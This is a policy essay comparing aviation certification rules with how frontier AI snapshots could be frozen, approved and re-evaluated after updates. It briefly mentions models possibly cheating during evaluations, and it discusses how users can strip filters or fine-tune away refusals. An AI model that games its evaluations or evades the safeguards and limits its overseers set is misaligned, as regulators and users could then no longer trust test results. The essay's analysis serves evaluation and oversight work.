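A freeze shorter than the tests would be useless to a developer. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR first has to learn how the model behaves and choose its tools, then restart runs when equipment or tasks break. People also have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. If the results lead the developer to change its safeguards, it must repeat some of the tests.

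Laboratory studies take much longer, so newer models had made Anthropic's biology studies out of date by the time they finished. Over a nine-month study, the horizon of the newest models would grow more than fivefold. No freeze could safely last that long just to let a study finish. When the evidence was unclear, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A standard could require the same, and its next version could incorporate the study's results.

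Anthropic also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. A freeze from one report to the next would be tolerable if it lasted three months and doubtful if it lasted six.

The legal waiting period Amodei proposes is near the short end of the range. A company would initially have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait would not stop the company from selling the model. It is meant to slow the cycle in which AI builds better AI, but it would also give testers time to work.

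Anthropic's 14-day version is barely long enough for METR to complete one evaluation. Ninety days would allow several, with time for repairs and retests. The delay to developers looks moderate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It estimates that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay. The delays exceed a single wait because the wait applies to each new model, but they stay fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These short delays are the proposal's main defect for people who want years of extra safety research, but they suggest that a 90-day pause is tolerable for a company that needs time to test a product.

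### A workable length

A freeze of about three months from the date of a recorded snapshot would suit both sides. It would give the developer time to test against a known standard, repair its safeguards and test again. Over three months, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8, which is within the typical uncertainty of METR's estimates, a factor of two in either direction. Over six months they would grow by a factor of 3.2, well outside that margin. Aviation's limits of three and five years would be far too long.

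A developer that needs longer could extend the freeze as aviation does, by moving the reference date forward. If it released the model 120 days after recording the snapshot, the model would have to meet the standard in force on day 30, so the standard would never be more than 90 days old at release. The developer would need to repeat only the tests that had changed in those first 30 days.

A three-month freeze would not protect the investment in a training run that began four months earlier. To protect it, the authority could freeze the slower-moving parts of the standard from notification until release, for up to perhaps a year: the list of hazards, the consequences, and the rules on who runs the tests and who sees the results. The developer would then know before training which kinds of danger it had to control, but not the exact tasks or tools the tests would use.

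The three-month figure depends on the current rate of progress. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same growth would take six or seven weeks, less than the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law. A regulator would then have to accept older tests or give developers too little time to finish them.

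## Machine learning inside aircraft: freezing the model itself

A freeze that starts from a recorded snapshot depends on the snapshot being a fixed product that someone can test and approve. Aviation regulators already face a small version of this problem, because manufacturers want to put neural networks into aircraft. Like frontier models, these networks get their behavior from trained weights, but they are far smaller and each does one job.

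### Learned and learning systems

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which the developer trains and then leaves unchanged, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of American and European policy, that the FAA's first approvals will focus on learned systems. In its guidance, EASA also expects the manufacturer to finish training before the model goes aboard and to keep strict control of which version each aircraft runs. Learning systems therefore have no route to approval for now.

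This restriction makes sense because test results for a network, like those for a wing, hold only while the design stays the same. A network that adjusted its weights on every flight would soon differ from the one the manufacturer tested, and two aircraft flying different routes would end up with different networks. The regulator would have to approve everything the network might learn, which is much harder to test than what it has already learned.

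A frontier snapshot is also a learned system, as long as nobody trains it further, but it would fall outside the rules EASA has proposed so far. Its proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without them. EASA plans to add generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Frontier models generate text, and developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning.

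EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 to bring the requirements of the EU AI Act into aviation. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not responded to them by 10 September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Until then, regulators have to handle early projects individually, often through special conditions.

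The industry standard that should supply the technical detail is also late. EUROCAE and SAE International, a European and an American standards body, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it as ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A six-month delay is tolerable for an airliner with a five-year application, but at the current rate, frontier models' time horizons more than triple in six months.

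The first edition will cover only less critical uses. Aviation sorts software into five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, where it would not affect safety. The committee has agreed on guidance for levels C and D but not for A or B, and EASA has said it will not initially accept machine learning at A or B either. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how a manufacturer develops a model and includes too little about how to evaluate the finished one.

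### Why line-by-line tracing fails

The FAA and EASA both accept a standard called DO-178C for ordinary aircraft software. As Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, the standard requires manufacturers to trace every requirement to code and to a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the manufacturer even if it works.

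Suppose a system is required to sound a warning below 1,000 feet. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the altitude with 1,000 and check both outcomes with two tests, one above and one below. A neural network that learned the same warning from recorded flights has no such line, because the rule is spread across thousands of weights that mean nothing individually.

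Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, also fails for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have run, so a low figure reveals untested parts. In a neural network, every neuron helps process every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and show almost nothing.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, so an aircraft's network isn't random. The difficulty is showing that it will respond correctly to inputs nobody has tried.

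Regulators want four kinds of evidence to fill the gap. First, the manufacturer defines the operating domain, the exact conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a network that reads runway signs, these might include sign type, distance, light and weather. EASA's June 2026 concept paper calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay summarizing it. The manufacturer can't show which rule produced an output, so it shows that the output came from conditions it had declared and tested.

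The training and test data must represent that domain. If every photograph of a sign was taken in daylight, the manufacturer has no evidence about night landings, however many photographs it has. The manufacturer must also record where the data came from and how it produced each version of the model.

Next, the manufacturer must set statistical limits on the network's errors, including errors on data it was not trained on. The FAA has listed six characteristics it expects applicants to turn into requirements, including the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

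The manufacturer also has to monitor the system in service, because a fixed model can become less reliable. If airports adopted a new style of sign, the network would make more mistakes even though its weights hadn't changed. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks how operators will detect this kind of drift, along with misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behavior.

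Much of DO-178C still works for simple networks. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) assessed a system designed for level C, with two dissimilar networks, against 23 objectives from DO-178C and a related standard. The system met 14 of them directly. The developers covered four more by testing the trained model instead of the final program, and justified the last five by the system's architecture. This was a research exercise, and it left out objectives that machine learning hardly affects, such as planning and quality assurance.

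The FAA has gone further by working with Collins Aerospace on a real product, a small network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. It replaces a calculation that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only level D. Collins gave the FAA the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the two agreed in writing on how the company could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA did not relax its usual level of assurance for the network. This is a useful precedent, though it involves a system whose mistakes a pilot can ignore.

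### A network checked at every point

Collision avoidance is a much harder case, because a wrong instruction could turn an aircraft toward the one it is trying to avoid. ACAS X, a new family of systems, uses a table of the best maneuver for each possible encounter, computed in advance. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal maneuvers needs more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes.

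A neural network can reproduce most of such a table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested a way to correct these errors on simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They compared the network's answer with the original table at every point of a grid covering the operating domain, and put every input the network got wrong into a small table of exceptions. The aircraft uses the exceptions table for those inputs and the network for all others.

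The best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes each, and their networks got at least 97% of the data right. For a hypothetical table of one million entries, that would leave up to 30,000 exceptions. With the exceptions included, the horizontal system was almost 1,000 times smaller than its original table, and the vertical one was more than 10 times smaller. Both gave the right answer at every point on the grid.

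The guarantee applies only at the grid points, while real encounters usually fall between them. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, and the tables for the full systems could be up to 10,000 times larger. The method treats the original table as correct, so it would copy any mistake in it.

The method also depends on freezing the weights. The exceptions apply only to one particular network, which would make different mistakes after retraining. Even a network with better overall accuracy could produce a dangerous output at a point where the old one was right, so the developers would have to check the whole grid again.

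Nobody can check a frontier model this way, because there is no table of correct answers and there are far too many inputs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts just ten tokens long, and real prompts are often much longer.

### What a frontier approval would cover

Fixing the weights would still help, because testers, regulators and users could confirm that they had the same snapshot, and a test result would apply to every copy. But in aviation, approval covers more than the weights. The draft standard treats the model and the software that processes its inputs and outputs as one unit. When a manufacturer changes the hardware or software that runs the model, EASA expects it to work out which evidence it must renew.

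For a frontier model, this surrounding software can matter as much as the weights. The same GPT-6 Astra snapshot produced both its worst and its near-perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, with only the reasoning effort and harness changed. An approval that named only the snapshot would have covered all of those setups. The table shows what else could change and how an approval might deal with it.

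| Part | What a change could do without altering the weights | Possible condition of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Let the model run attacks it could previously only describe | A list of permitted kinds of tool |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Encourage or discourage risky behavior | A dated record of every version, with key tests repeated after major changes |
| Retrieval (looking up documents while answering) | Supply knowledge the model lacks | A new test when the document collection changes substantially |
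| Computing time | Allow longer reasoning or more attempts | A limit on both |
| Safety filters | Let through requests that an earlier version blocked | A minimum success rate on secret test requests |

These conditions would work like the operating limitations on a type certificate. In the invented hacking test, the snapshot with a 4% chance of success per attempt broke into about 13 networks, below the threshold of 20. If the developer later allowed 20 attempts per network instead of ten, the same snapshot would break into about 22. An approval could therefore limit the snapshot to 16 attempts per network, enough to break into about 19. An attacker could get around that limit by opening a second account, so it would be safer to test the model with many more attempts than the product allows.

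The developer can enforce such conditions most easily in its own app. Companies that pay to use the model in their own software write their own prompts and connect their own tools, so the developer would have to impose the conditions by contract and check that customers comply. If the developer releases the weights for download, it can't enforce the conditions at all. A regulator approving downloadable weights should therefore assume users will remove the filters and add the best tools they can find.

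Aviation has a useful rule for changes around a fixed product. The DO-330 standard covers how manufacturers qualify the software tools they use to develop or check aircraft software. As Zietsman describes it, if a tool's operating environment changes, the manufacturer must show that the new environment is equivalent or qualify the tool again. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that gave an approved snapshot access to the web would have to show that the earlier tests still applied. This could work for a few large changes a year, but not for filters that the developer adjusts every day, since a single evaluation can take a week or two. For those, the approval would have to set limits in advance and let the developer make changes freely within them.

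Zietsman, who is promoting his own framework for AI governance documents, argues that aviation's requirements for traceability and evidence could apply to a system prompt even though they don't fit the model. A prompt is a fixed text, so a reviewer can check whether it includes a definition of success, a way to verify the results and the conditions under which it needs review. This would catch careless instructions, but the model may not follow even a well-written prompt. Measuring how often it does requires testing the two together.

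The operating domain is a bigger obstacle. A network that suggests cruising altitudes can detect an input outside its range, but a general-purpose model has no such boundary, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question in the same words. The developer could publish a list of permitted uses, but an attacker would ignore it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's June paper treats artificial general intelligence as outside what regulators can certify at present, but would cautiously allow ready-made language models in uses where a failure would do limited harm.

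That approach suggests approving a particular use instead of the whole model. An airline might use a language model to summarize maintenance reports, with an engineer checking every summary against the original. The task has a clear domain, and EASA says that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. But approving this use would not show whether the same snapshot could help someone else build a weapon.

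For dangers like that, the regulator would need to know the most anyone could do with the snapshot, using the best tools and with its filters removed. Testers can look for this upper limit without defining an operating domain, but can only estimate it with the methods available at the time. Better tools could raise the limit a few months later. Approval of a frontier snapshot would therefore need an expiry date even if the weights never changed.

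## When a changed aircraft or a retrained model must meet newer rules

Developers keep training their models after release, so an approval for a single version would soon apply to one that few people still use. Aircraft manufacturers also keep changing approved designs, by lengthening the fuselage, fitting new engines and rewriting the software. Manufacturers would put off improvements, including safety improvements, if every change brought the whole aircraft under current rules, but they could build an almost new aircraft under decades-old rules if no change did. The FAA's compromise is the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101.

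### How the FAA sorts changes

The FAA (2000) rewrote the rule because manufacturers were bringing out fewer completely new designs and making more repeated changes to approved ones. Until then, a changed aircraft generally kept the rules in its existing certificate. The FAA imposed newer ones if it found the old ones inadequate for a new or completely redesigned part. Since 2000, the newer rules have been the default, and the FAA works through a change in three steps:

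1. It asks whether the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". If so, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate under the eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), and the whole aircraft must meet the rules in force on the date of that application.
2. Otherwise, the change and every area it affects must by default meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applied for the change, under the eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*.
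3. The manufacturer may use an older version of a rule if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it doesn't affect the area in question, or that meeting the current version would add little to safety or be impractical.

An applicant who uses an older version of a rule can't go back further than the version in the aircraft's certificate, and must still meet a few retroactive rules. Most light aircraft still keep the rules in their certificates unless the FAA finds a change significant.

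Suppose a manufacturer fits larger engines to an airliner that the FAA certified in 1990, and the FAA considers the change significant. The engines, their mounts and the parts of the wing that carry the new loads must meet today's rules. The passenger seats can stay under the 1990 rules because the engines don't affect them. If a newer wiring rule would require rerouting cables through the whole wing for a small gain in safety, the manufacturer can ask the FAA to accept an older version of that rule.

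If the FAA instead found that the new engines were not a significant change, the manufacturer could use older rules for the engines too. A change is automatically significant if it doesn't retain the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, such as replacing an all-metal wing with a composite one. A change is also automatically significant if the assumptions used for certification no longer hold after it. FAA guidance gives the examples of pressurizing a previously unpressurized fuselage and converting a land aircraft to operate from water.

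The FAA must also consider each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". Otherwise, a manufacturer could split one large redesign into ten small ones and stay under the old rules.

### Nearly sixty years on one certificate

The FAA issued the type certificate for the Boeing 737-100 in December 1967. By January 2020, it had amended that certificate 13 times, according to the SCC (2020), a special committee that reviewed the agency's certification process. The later models belong to three families, which the FAA began approving in 1984, 1997 and 2017. In August 2026, it amended the certificate again for the 737-7 (Boeing, *FAA certifies 737-7*, 2026). Before doing so, it required revised flight-control software, an updated crew-alerting system and a redesigned engine anti-ice system, partly to satisfy a 2020 law (Aerospace Testing International, *Boeing 737-7 certified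 for service*, 2026). A draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737 lists 17 models under the same certificate.

Boeing applied for approval of the 737-8, the first of the MAX family, on 30 June 2012. The FAA approved it on 8 March 2017, less than four months before the application would have expired. After two MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a certification basis that mixed rules from 1967, 2012 and many dates in between, plus a few later ones that Boeing chose to follow. The basis also included exceptions to about 40 regulations.

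The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The rule had worked well for separate changes but poorly for their cumulative effects, for interactions between systems and for the demands on pilots.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing had kept this sensor from the previous generation, and nothing else on the MAX affected how it worked, so it counted neither as a change nor as an area affected by one. But a wrong reading from it could now make the aircraft dive. From preliminary information, the team concluded that both accidents appeared to involve this interaction between the sensor and MCAS.

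The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that manufacturers also examine areas "affecting a change", and that regulators presume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It criticized the FAA's guidance on when a change needs a new certificate for focusing on large structural changes and not treating new software or a new crew role as substantial.

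### How much change makes a new aircraft

In 2024, the FAA set up an advisory committee to propose clearer tests. Its industry members wrote most of the recommendations. The committee rejected the simplest test, a single limit on how much an aircraft's weight or thrust could grow before it needed a new certificate, because the amount of checking an aircraft needs depends on what else has changed (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, 2024). The thrust of the Piper J-3 Cub, a small two-seater, grew by 188% under one certificate. Thrust or weight grew by up to 87% on one Cessna business jet and by about 30% on Airbus's single-aisle airliners. None of these increases meant that most of the aircraft had to be checked again.

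The committee proposed that a large aircraft should need a new certificate when at least three of these five characteristics change:

- the main configuration or overall construction, for example if the engines move from the tail to the wings;
- the airframe, for example if the fuselage becomes more than 40% longer or the wing area grows by more than 30%;
- the systems, if the changes extensively alter how they fit together or how the crew works with them;
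- the principle of propulsion;
- thrust or maximum takeoff weight, if either changes by more than 45%.

When the committee applied this test to past projects, it found a few that had kept their old certificates but might now need new ones. One had increased the aircraft's wing area by 43% and its takeoff weight by 57%, and had added new cockpit displays and engine controls. Another past project would keep its certificate because it met only one criterion: it had increased thrust by 88%, but wing area by only 20% and fuselage length by 23%. A manufacturer that knows the thresholds could still make a very large change by staying just below several of them.

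The result also depends on which earlier version the FAA uses for comparison. In one of the committee's examples, a manufacturer adds 9% to an aircraft's takeoff weight, then updates the cockpit displays, then adds another 10% to the weight. The last version is 10% heavier than the one before it, but the committee would count 19% when deciding whether the change is significant, because the aircraft's structure is still held to the same rules as the original. The count would restart only after the manufacturer brought the affected area up to the latest rules.

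To decide whether a changed aircraft needs a new certificate, a working group of aviation authorities wanted to compare it with a "reference type design", meaning the last version whose whole design the manufacturer had shown to comply. Members of the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee generally disliked this idea and feared it would hold back new versions of existing aircraft. The committee's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) sets out a compromise that would let a manufacturer make a later version its new reference, but only after showing that the whole aircraft met the rules of a single date, without using the changed product rule's exceptions.

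The committee would be much more lenient with existing designs. The new test wouldn't apply to changes for which a manufacturer applied within five years of the new rule, and designs already past the thresholds could grow by up to another 10% in each measured characteristic. The committee expected many approved designs to be near or past the thresholds already, so these terms would grandfather the old, heavily amended designs that prompted the reform.

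The committee's 2026 proposals on assumptions are more useful for AI. They would define the assumptions used for certification as the operating conditions, system architecture, behavior and intended uses under which the manufacturer showed compliance. A change would invalidate these assumptions if it created or altered hazards so much that the original way of showing compliance no longer worked. A manufacturer unsure whether a change affected some part of the aircraft would have to investigate, and that part would count as affected if the manufacturer didn't investigate or the results were inconclusive. For system safety, the affected area would include everything that contributes to the same possible failure. This would probably have covered the sensor that fed MCAS.

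The committee and the authorities still disagree about whether a new rule can make a change significant. The authorities argue that if a manufacturer redesigns a cockpit after a regulator has tightened its rule on crew alerts, for example, the old assumptions about alerts may no longer be good enough. The committee would look only at the change. It argues that officials would apply the authorities' approach unpredictably, that the approach could discourage safety improvements to older aircraft, and that regulators can already impose important rules retroactively.

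Under the FAA charter, the committee could only advise, and its term ended on 15 July 2026. The version of section 21.101 in force in mid-August didn't include the committee's proposals.

### When a retrained model is still the same model

In the EU, whether a retrained model counts as new depends on who retrains it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and it remains the same model however its original provider changes it afterwards. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the other company can use up to 3 × 10²⁵ without taking on any of a provider's duties. Above that threshold, its duties cover only the modification. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's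 Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

A changed aircraft that stays on the same certificate can sometimes keep to the old rules. In the EU, the original provider of a retrained model must still use state-of-the-art tests even if the law treats it as the same model, so the standard isn't frozen.

The exception is the transition period for models that were on the market before August 2025. If a model still counts as the same one after further training, its provider could apparently keep improving it until August 2027 without complying with the rules. Unlike the 737's old rules, this advantage has an end date.

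For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 111 of the EU AI Act is closer to the changed product rule. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly. The cutoff was originally 2 August 2026, but the amended text ties it to the date the high-risk rules start to apply, so postponing the rules also exempts more systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change.

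Lawmakers allowed far less time for an easier duty. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

California's S.B. 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law mostly lets large developers decide what counts as substantially modified, but they must explain in their frameworks how they decide. In aviation, the FAA makes the equivalent decision, and a manufacturer that disagrees has to persuade the agency.

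### A large gain without a new model

Google DeepMind's framework calls for another risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities. Gemini 3 Deep Think shows both the strength and the weakness of this capability-based test. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini 3 spends much more computing time on a problem and explores several lines of reasoning before it answers. The version that Google released in February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose rules a model must infer from a few examples. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, so Deep Think failed less than a quarter as often.

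On any ordinary reading, that is a meaningful new capability. A rule based only on training compute might not have covered it, since longer reasoning at the time of use doesn't add to that total. The EU's one-third test wouldn't have applied, because Google was changing its own model.

But visual puzzles aren't dangerous, and a high score on them doesn't show that Deep Think is any better at breaking into networks, though it is a good reason to test for that. The main difficulty with using capability as the trigger is that a developer has to test the new version to learn whether it needs testing. If the developer also picks the benchmarks, it can pick ones that show little improvement. A regulator could reduce the problem by naming a few general, easy-to-run benchmarks in advance and requiring the full danger tests whenever a score on any of them jumped.

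### Five small updates

Gradual improvement is harder to catch than a jump. In the invented hacking test, the snapshot breaks into about 13 of the 40 networks, and the threshold is 20. Suppose the regulator requires a full new evaluation if an update raises the expected score by more than 3 networks over the previous version, or uses more than a third of the original training compute. The developer then releases one update a month.

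| Version | Chance per attempt | Networks broken into | Rise over previous version | Rise over original | Added training compute, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% | 13.4 | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 4.6% | 15.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Update 2 | 5.2% | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 16% |
| Update 3 | 5.8% | 18.0 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 24% |
| Update 4 | 6.4% | 19.4 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 32% |
| Update 5 | 7.0% | 20.6 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 40% |

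Each update raises the score by less than 2 networks and uses at most 8% of the original compute, so none requires a new evaluation. But the fifth update takes the model over the threshold.

The committee's approach to aircraft weight would solve this. If the regulator compares each update with the last version that had a full evaluation, the second update requires a new evaluation, because the total rise has reached 3.1. The count then restarts at 16.5, and the fifth update requires another evaluation before its release. Adding up the compute works less well. The total passes a third only at the fifth update, so in this example the developer gets no warning before the model reaches the threshold.

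Under California's S.B. 53, the compute used for later fine-tuning is added to that of the original training run to determine whether a model is large enough to be covered. The European Commission's published explanation of the one-third test doesn't specify whether several modifications count together. If they don't, five companies could modify a model in turn, each using 10% of the original compute, and none would become its provider even though the modifications together used half the original compute.

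An expiry date helps but isn't enough. If every approval lasted three months, the model would need a full evaluation at the third update. It would break into 18 networks and pass. The fifth update would cross the threshold a month before the next evaluation was due.

The developer might also miss the trend by accident. If the networks are equally hard and the attempts independent, chance alone typically changes the result of a single test by about 3 networks, twice as much as any update adds. The developer could honestly report five times that the model hadn't measurably changed. To compare two versions to within about one network, the developer would have to run the test around 20 times on each. Testing that much every month may be impractical, which is another reason to compare the model with the last version that was fully evaluated, since the difference has had time to grow.

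### Which trigger to use

The trigger for a new evaluation can be based on compute, capability, or the assumptions behind the original evaluation. Even for quite ordinary changes to a model, some of these triggers would require a new evaluation and others would not.

| Change | Training compute | Measured capability | Declared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief retraining that removes most refusals | No new evaluation | None, if the original test already used a version without refusals | New evaluation if the approval relied on refusals |
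| Ten times more reasoning time per answer | No new evaluation | New evaluation if the score rises enough | New evaluation if the time exceeds the declared limit |
| Long training on rarely used languages | New evaluation if the run is large enough | Probably none | A short check that the dangerous abilities haven't changed |
| Permission to act on live websites | No new evaluation | None, if the test already included such tools | New evaluation if the approval assumed no such access |

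Training compute has the advantage that a developer knows it before training begins and an auditor can check it against the records. But like an aircraft's weight, which often rises when a design changes a lot, it doesn't measure how much of the old evidence is still valid. A few hours of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, and a huge training run may teach it little that is dangerous. Compute is still useful as a backstop, so that nobody can put an enormous amount of new training into a model without having it reviewed again.

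Measured capability is a closer indicator of danger, and any scheme needs it. But it misses changes in what people can do with an ability the model already has. The 737's sensor was as good as before, but a new system now depended on it. Likewise, a model's ability to find software flaws may stay the same while the developer gives it access to live websites, where it can exploit those flaws.

Whether the declared assumptions still hold is the criterion that transfers best to AI, because it addresses whether the old evaluation still supports the approval. The conditions attached to a snapshot's approval could serve as the list of assumptions. For the hacking test, they might be ten attempts per network, no access to the open internet, filters that block at least 95% of the secret test requests, and no further training. If an update broke one of these assumptions, the developer would have to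 re-evaluate every hazard that depended on it, using current tests.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models already contains a similar requirement. A provider that follows it must update its risk report if further training, new tools, more computing time per answer or anything else materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

Assumptions can be vague, and this has caused trouble in aviation for years. The 2019 review team found that FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the changed product rule. Members of the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee described a perception that regulators were using the assumptions test as a "wild card" to declare changes significant, and the authorities called one of the committee's draft definitions ambiguous. An AI developer that wrote its own list of assumptions would have the opposite temptation,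 because it could promise "appropriate safeguards" and then claim that every update had kept them. The assumptions should therefore include numbers wherever possible, and an outside evaluator should approve them before the first release.

Retraining also makes it hard to tell what a change affects. If a manufacturer replaces a wing, engineers can measure strain along the fuselage to find where the readings match those from the unmodified aircraft, and the old evidence still applies beyond that point. Nobody can trace the effects of retraining through a model's weights like this, and training on computer code might also improve the model's help with chemistry. The committee's rule for doubtful cases works well here. The developer could run a short set of tests for each hazard, and unless the results clearly matched the old ones, the hazard would count as affected and need a full evaluation.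 For changes outside the weights, such as a better filter for violent images, the developer could usually show that the earlier results for hacking still applied.

Impracticality is a weaker reason for letting AI developers use old tests than for letting aircraft manufacturers follow old rules. Meeting a new rule can force a manufacturer to redesign parts that already work. An AI developer may only have to spend a week or two on another test, although a bad result could take much longer to address. Urgent repairs should be an exception. If users discover a way around a model's filters, the developer should be able to block it the same day and finish testing afterwards, as long as the repair only tightens the safeguards. The committee proposed a comparable exemption for changes that make an existing aircraft safer.

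### Approving changes in advance

If every broken assumption caused a delay, developers that update their models monthly would spend much of their time waiting. The US Food and Drug Administration avoids similar delays for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

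Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test images. The company couldn't use the plan to add tumor detection, because that would change the software's purpose.

A frontier developer could write a similar plan for routine maintenance. It might cover daily filter updates that keep the blocking rate above 95%, and retraining that keeps the hacking score within 3 networks of the last full evaluation. Of the five updates in the example, the plan would have covered the first but not the second.

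Plans like this work for medical devices because each device has a defined purpose and its manufacturer can predict what retraining will do. A frontier developer often can't predict what further training will teach its model, so it could plan the limits of a change more easily than the change itself. No plan should cover a new pre-training run, because the run produces new weights and almost none of the old test results would apply to them. An aircraft manufacturer in that position has to apply for a new certificate.

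## Hazards the frozen rules did not foresee

The changed product rule applies only when a manufacturer changes a product. A standard can also fail because nobody thought of a hazard when writing it, or because a danger appears after thousands of people depend on the product. The FAA can therefore add requirements for a single aircraft before approving it, write requirements for a kind of aircraft that has no rules, and order repairs to aircraft already in service. A five-year freeze would be hard to defend without these powers, but they also mean that the rules a manufacturer must meet can change after it applies.

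### Extra requirements for one design

Section 21.17 holds an applicant to the rules in effect on its application date and to any special conditions the FAA prescribes, which can come later. Under the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the FAA may prescribe a special condition only if its regulations lack adequate standards "because of a novel or unusual design feature", and the condition must aim at the level of safety the regulations already provide. A new kind of battery therefore doesn't allow the FAA to hold one manufacturer to a higher level of safety than everyone else.

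Many special conditions deal with modest novelties. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for a Gulfstream business jet, for example, covers a therapeutic oxygen system. Judging by its serial number, 25-885-SC, the agency has probably written hundreds of special conditions for large aircraft alone. Another, listed by the repair-station association ARSA (2026), covers a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757, an airliner designed around 1980. The modification connects previously isolated electronics to outside networks, which exposes the aircraft to hackers.

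European law allows special conditions in more situations than American law does. EASA can also write one if the intended use is unconventional, or if experience with similar aircraft or "newly identified hazards" show that unsafe conditions may develop. Its guidance gives volcanic ash as an example of such a hazard. The American wording fits that danger poorly because an engine that ash could stop may have no unusual features.

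When no rule or special condition covers a danger, the FAA can still, as a last resort, refuse to certify an aircraft with an unsafe feature. This test is much less predictable than a special condition, because the regulation doesn't define "unsafe" and the FAA makes its finding after the manufacturer has built and tested the aircraft. With a special condition, the manufacturer knows what it must achieve, often while it can still change the design cheaply. If a regulator used the unsafe-feature test often, the frozen rules would be nearly worthless.

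### How special conditions become general rules

A special condition is meant for something novel, but the FAA may issue the same one for years. Starting with the Boeing 787, which it approved in 2011, the agency has written special conditions against electronic intrusion for every new large airplane and for relevant changes to older ones. The FAA (2024) proposed a general cybersecurity rule in August 2024, but it was still publishing individual conditions in June 2026, including the one for the 757.

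By then, a network connection was not unusual, and any manufacturer could predict the special condition from earlier ones. The FAA can also save time by reusing the text. In March 2026, the FAA (2026) noted in another special condition that it had already sought public comment on the substance in several earlier cases.

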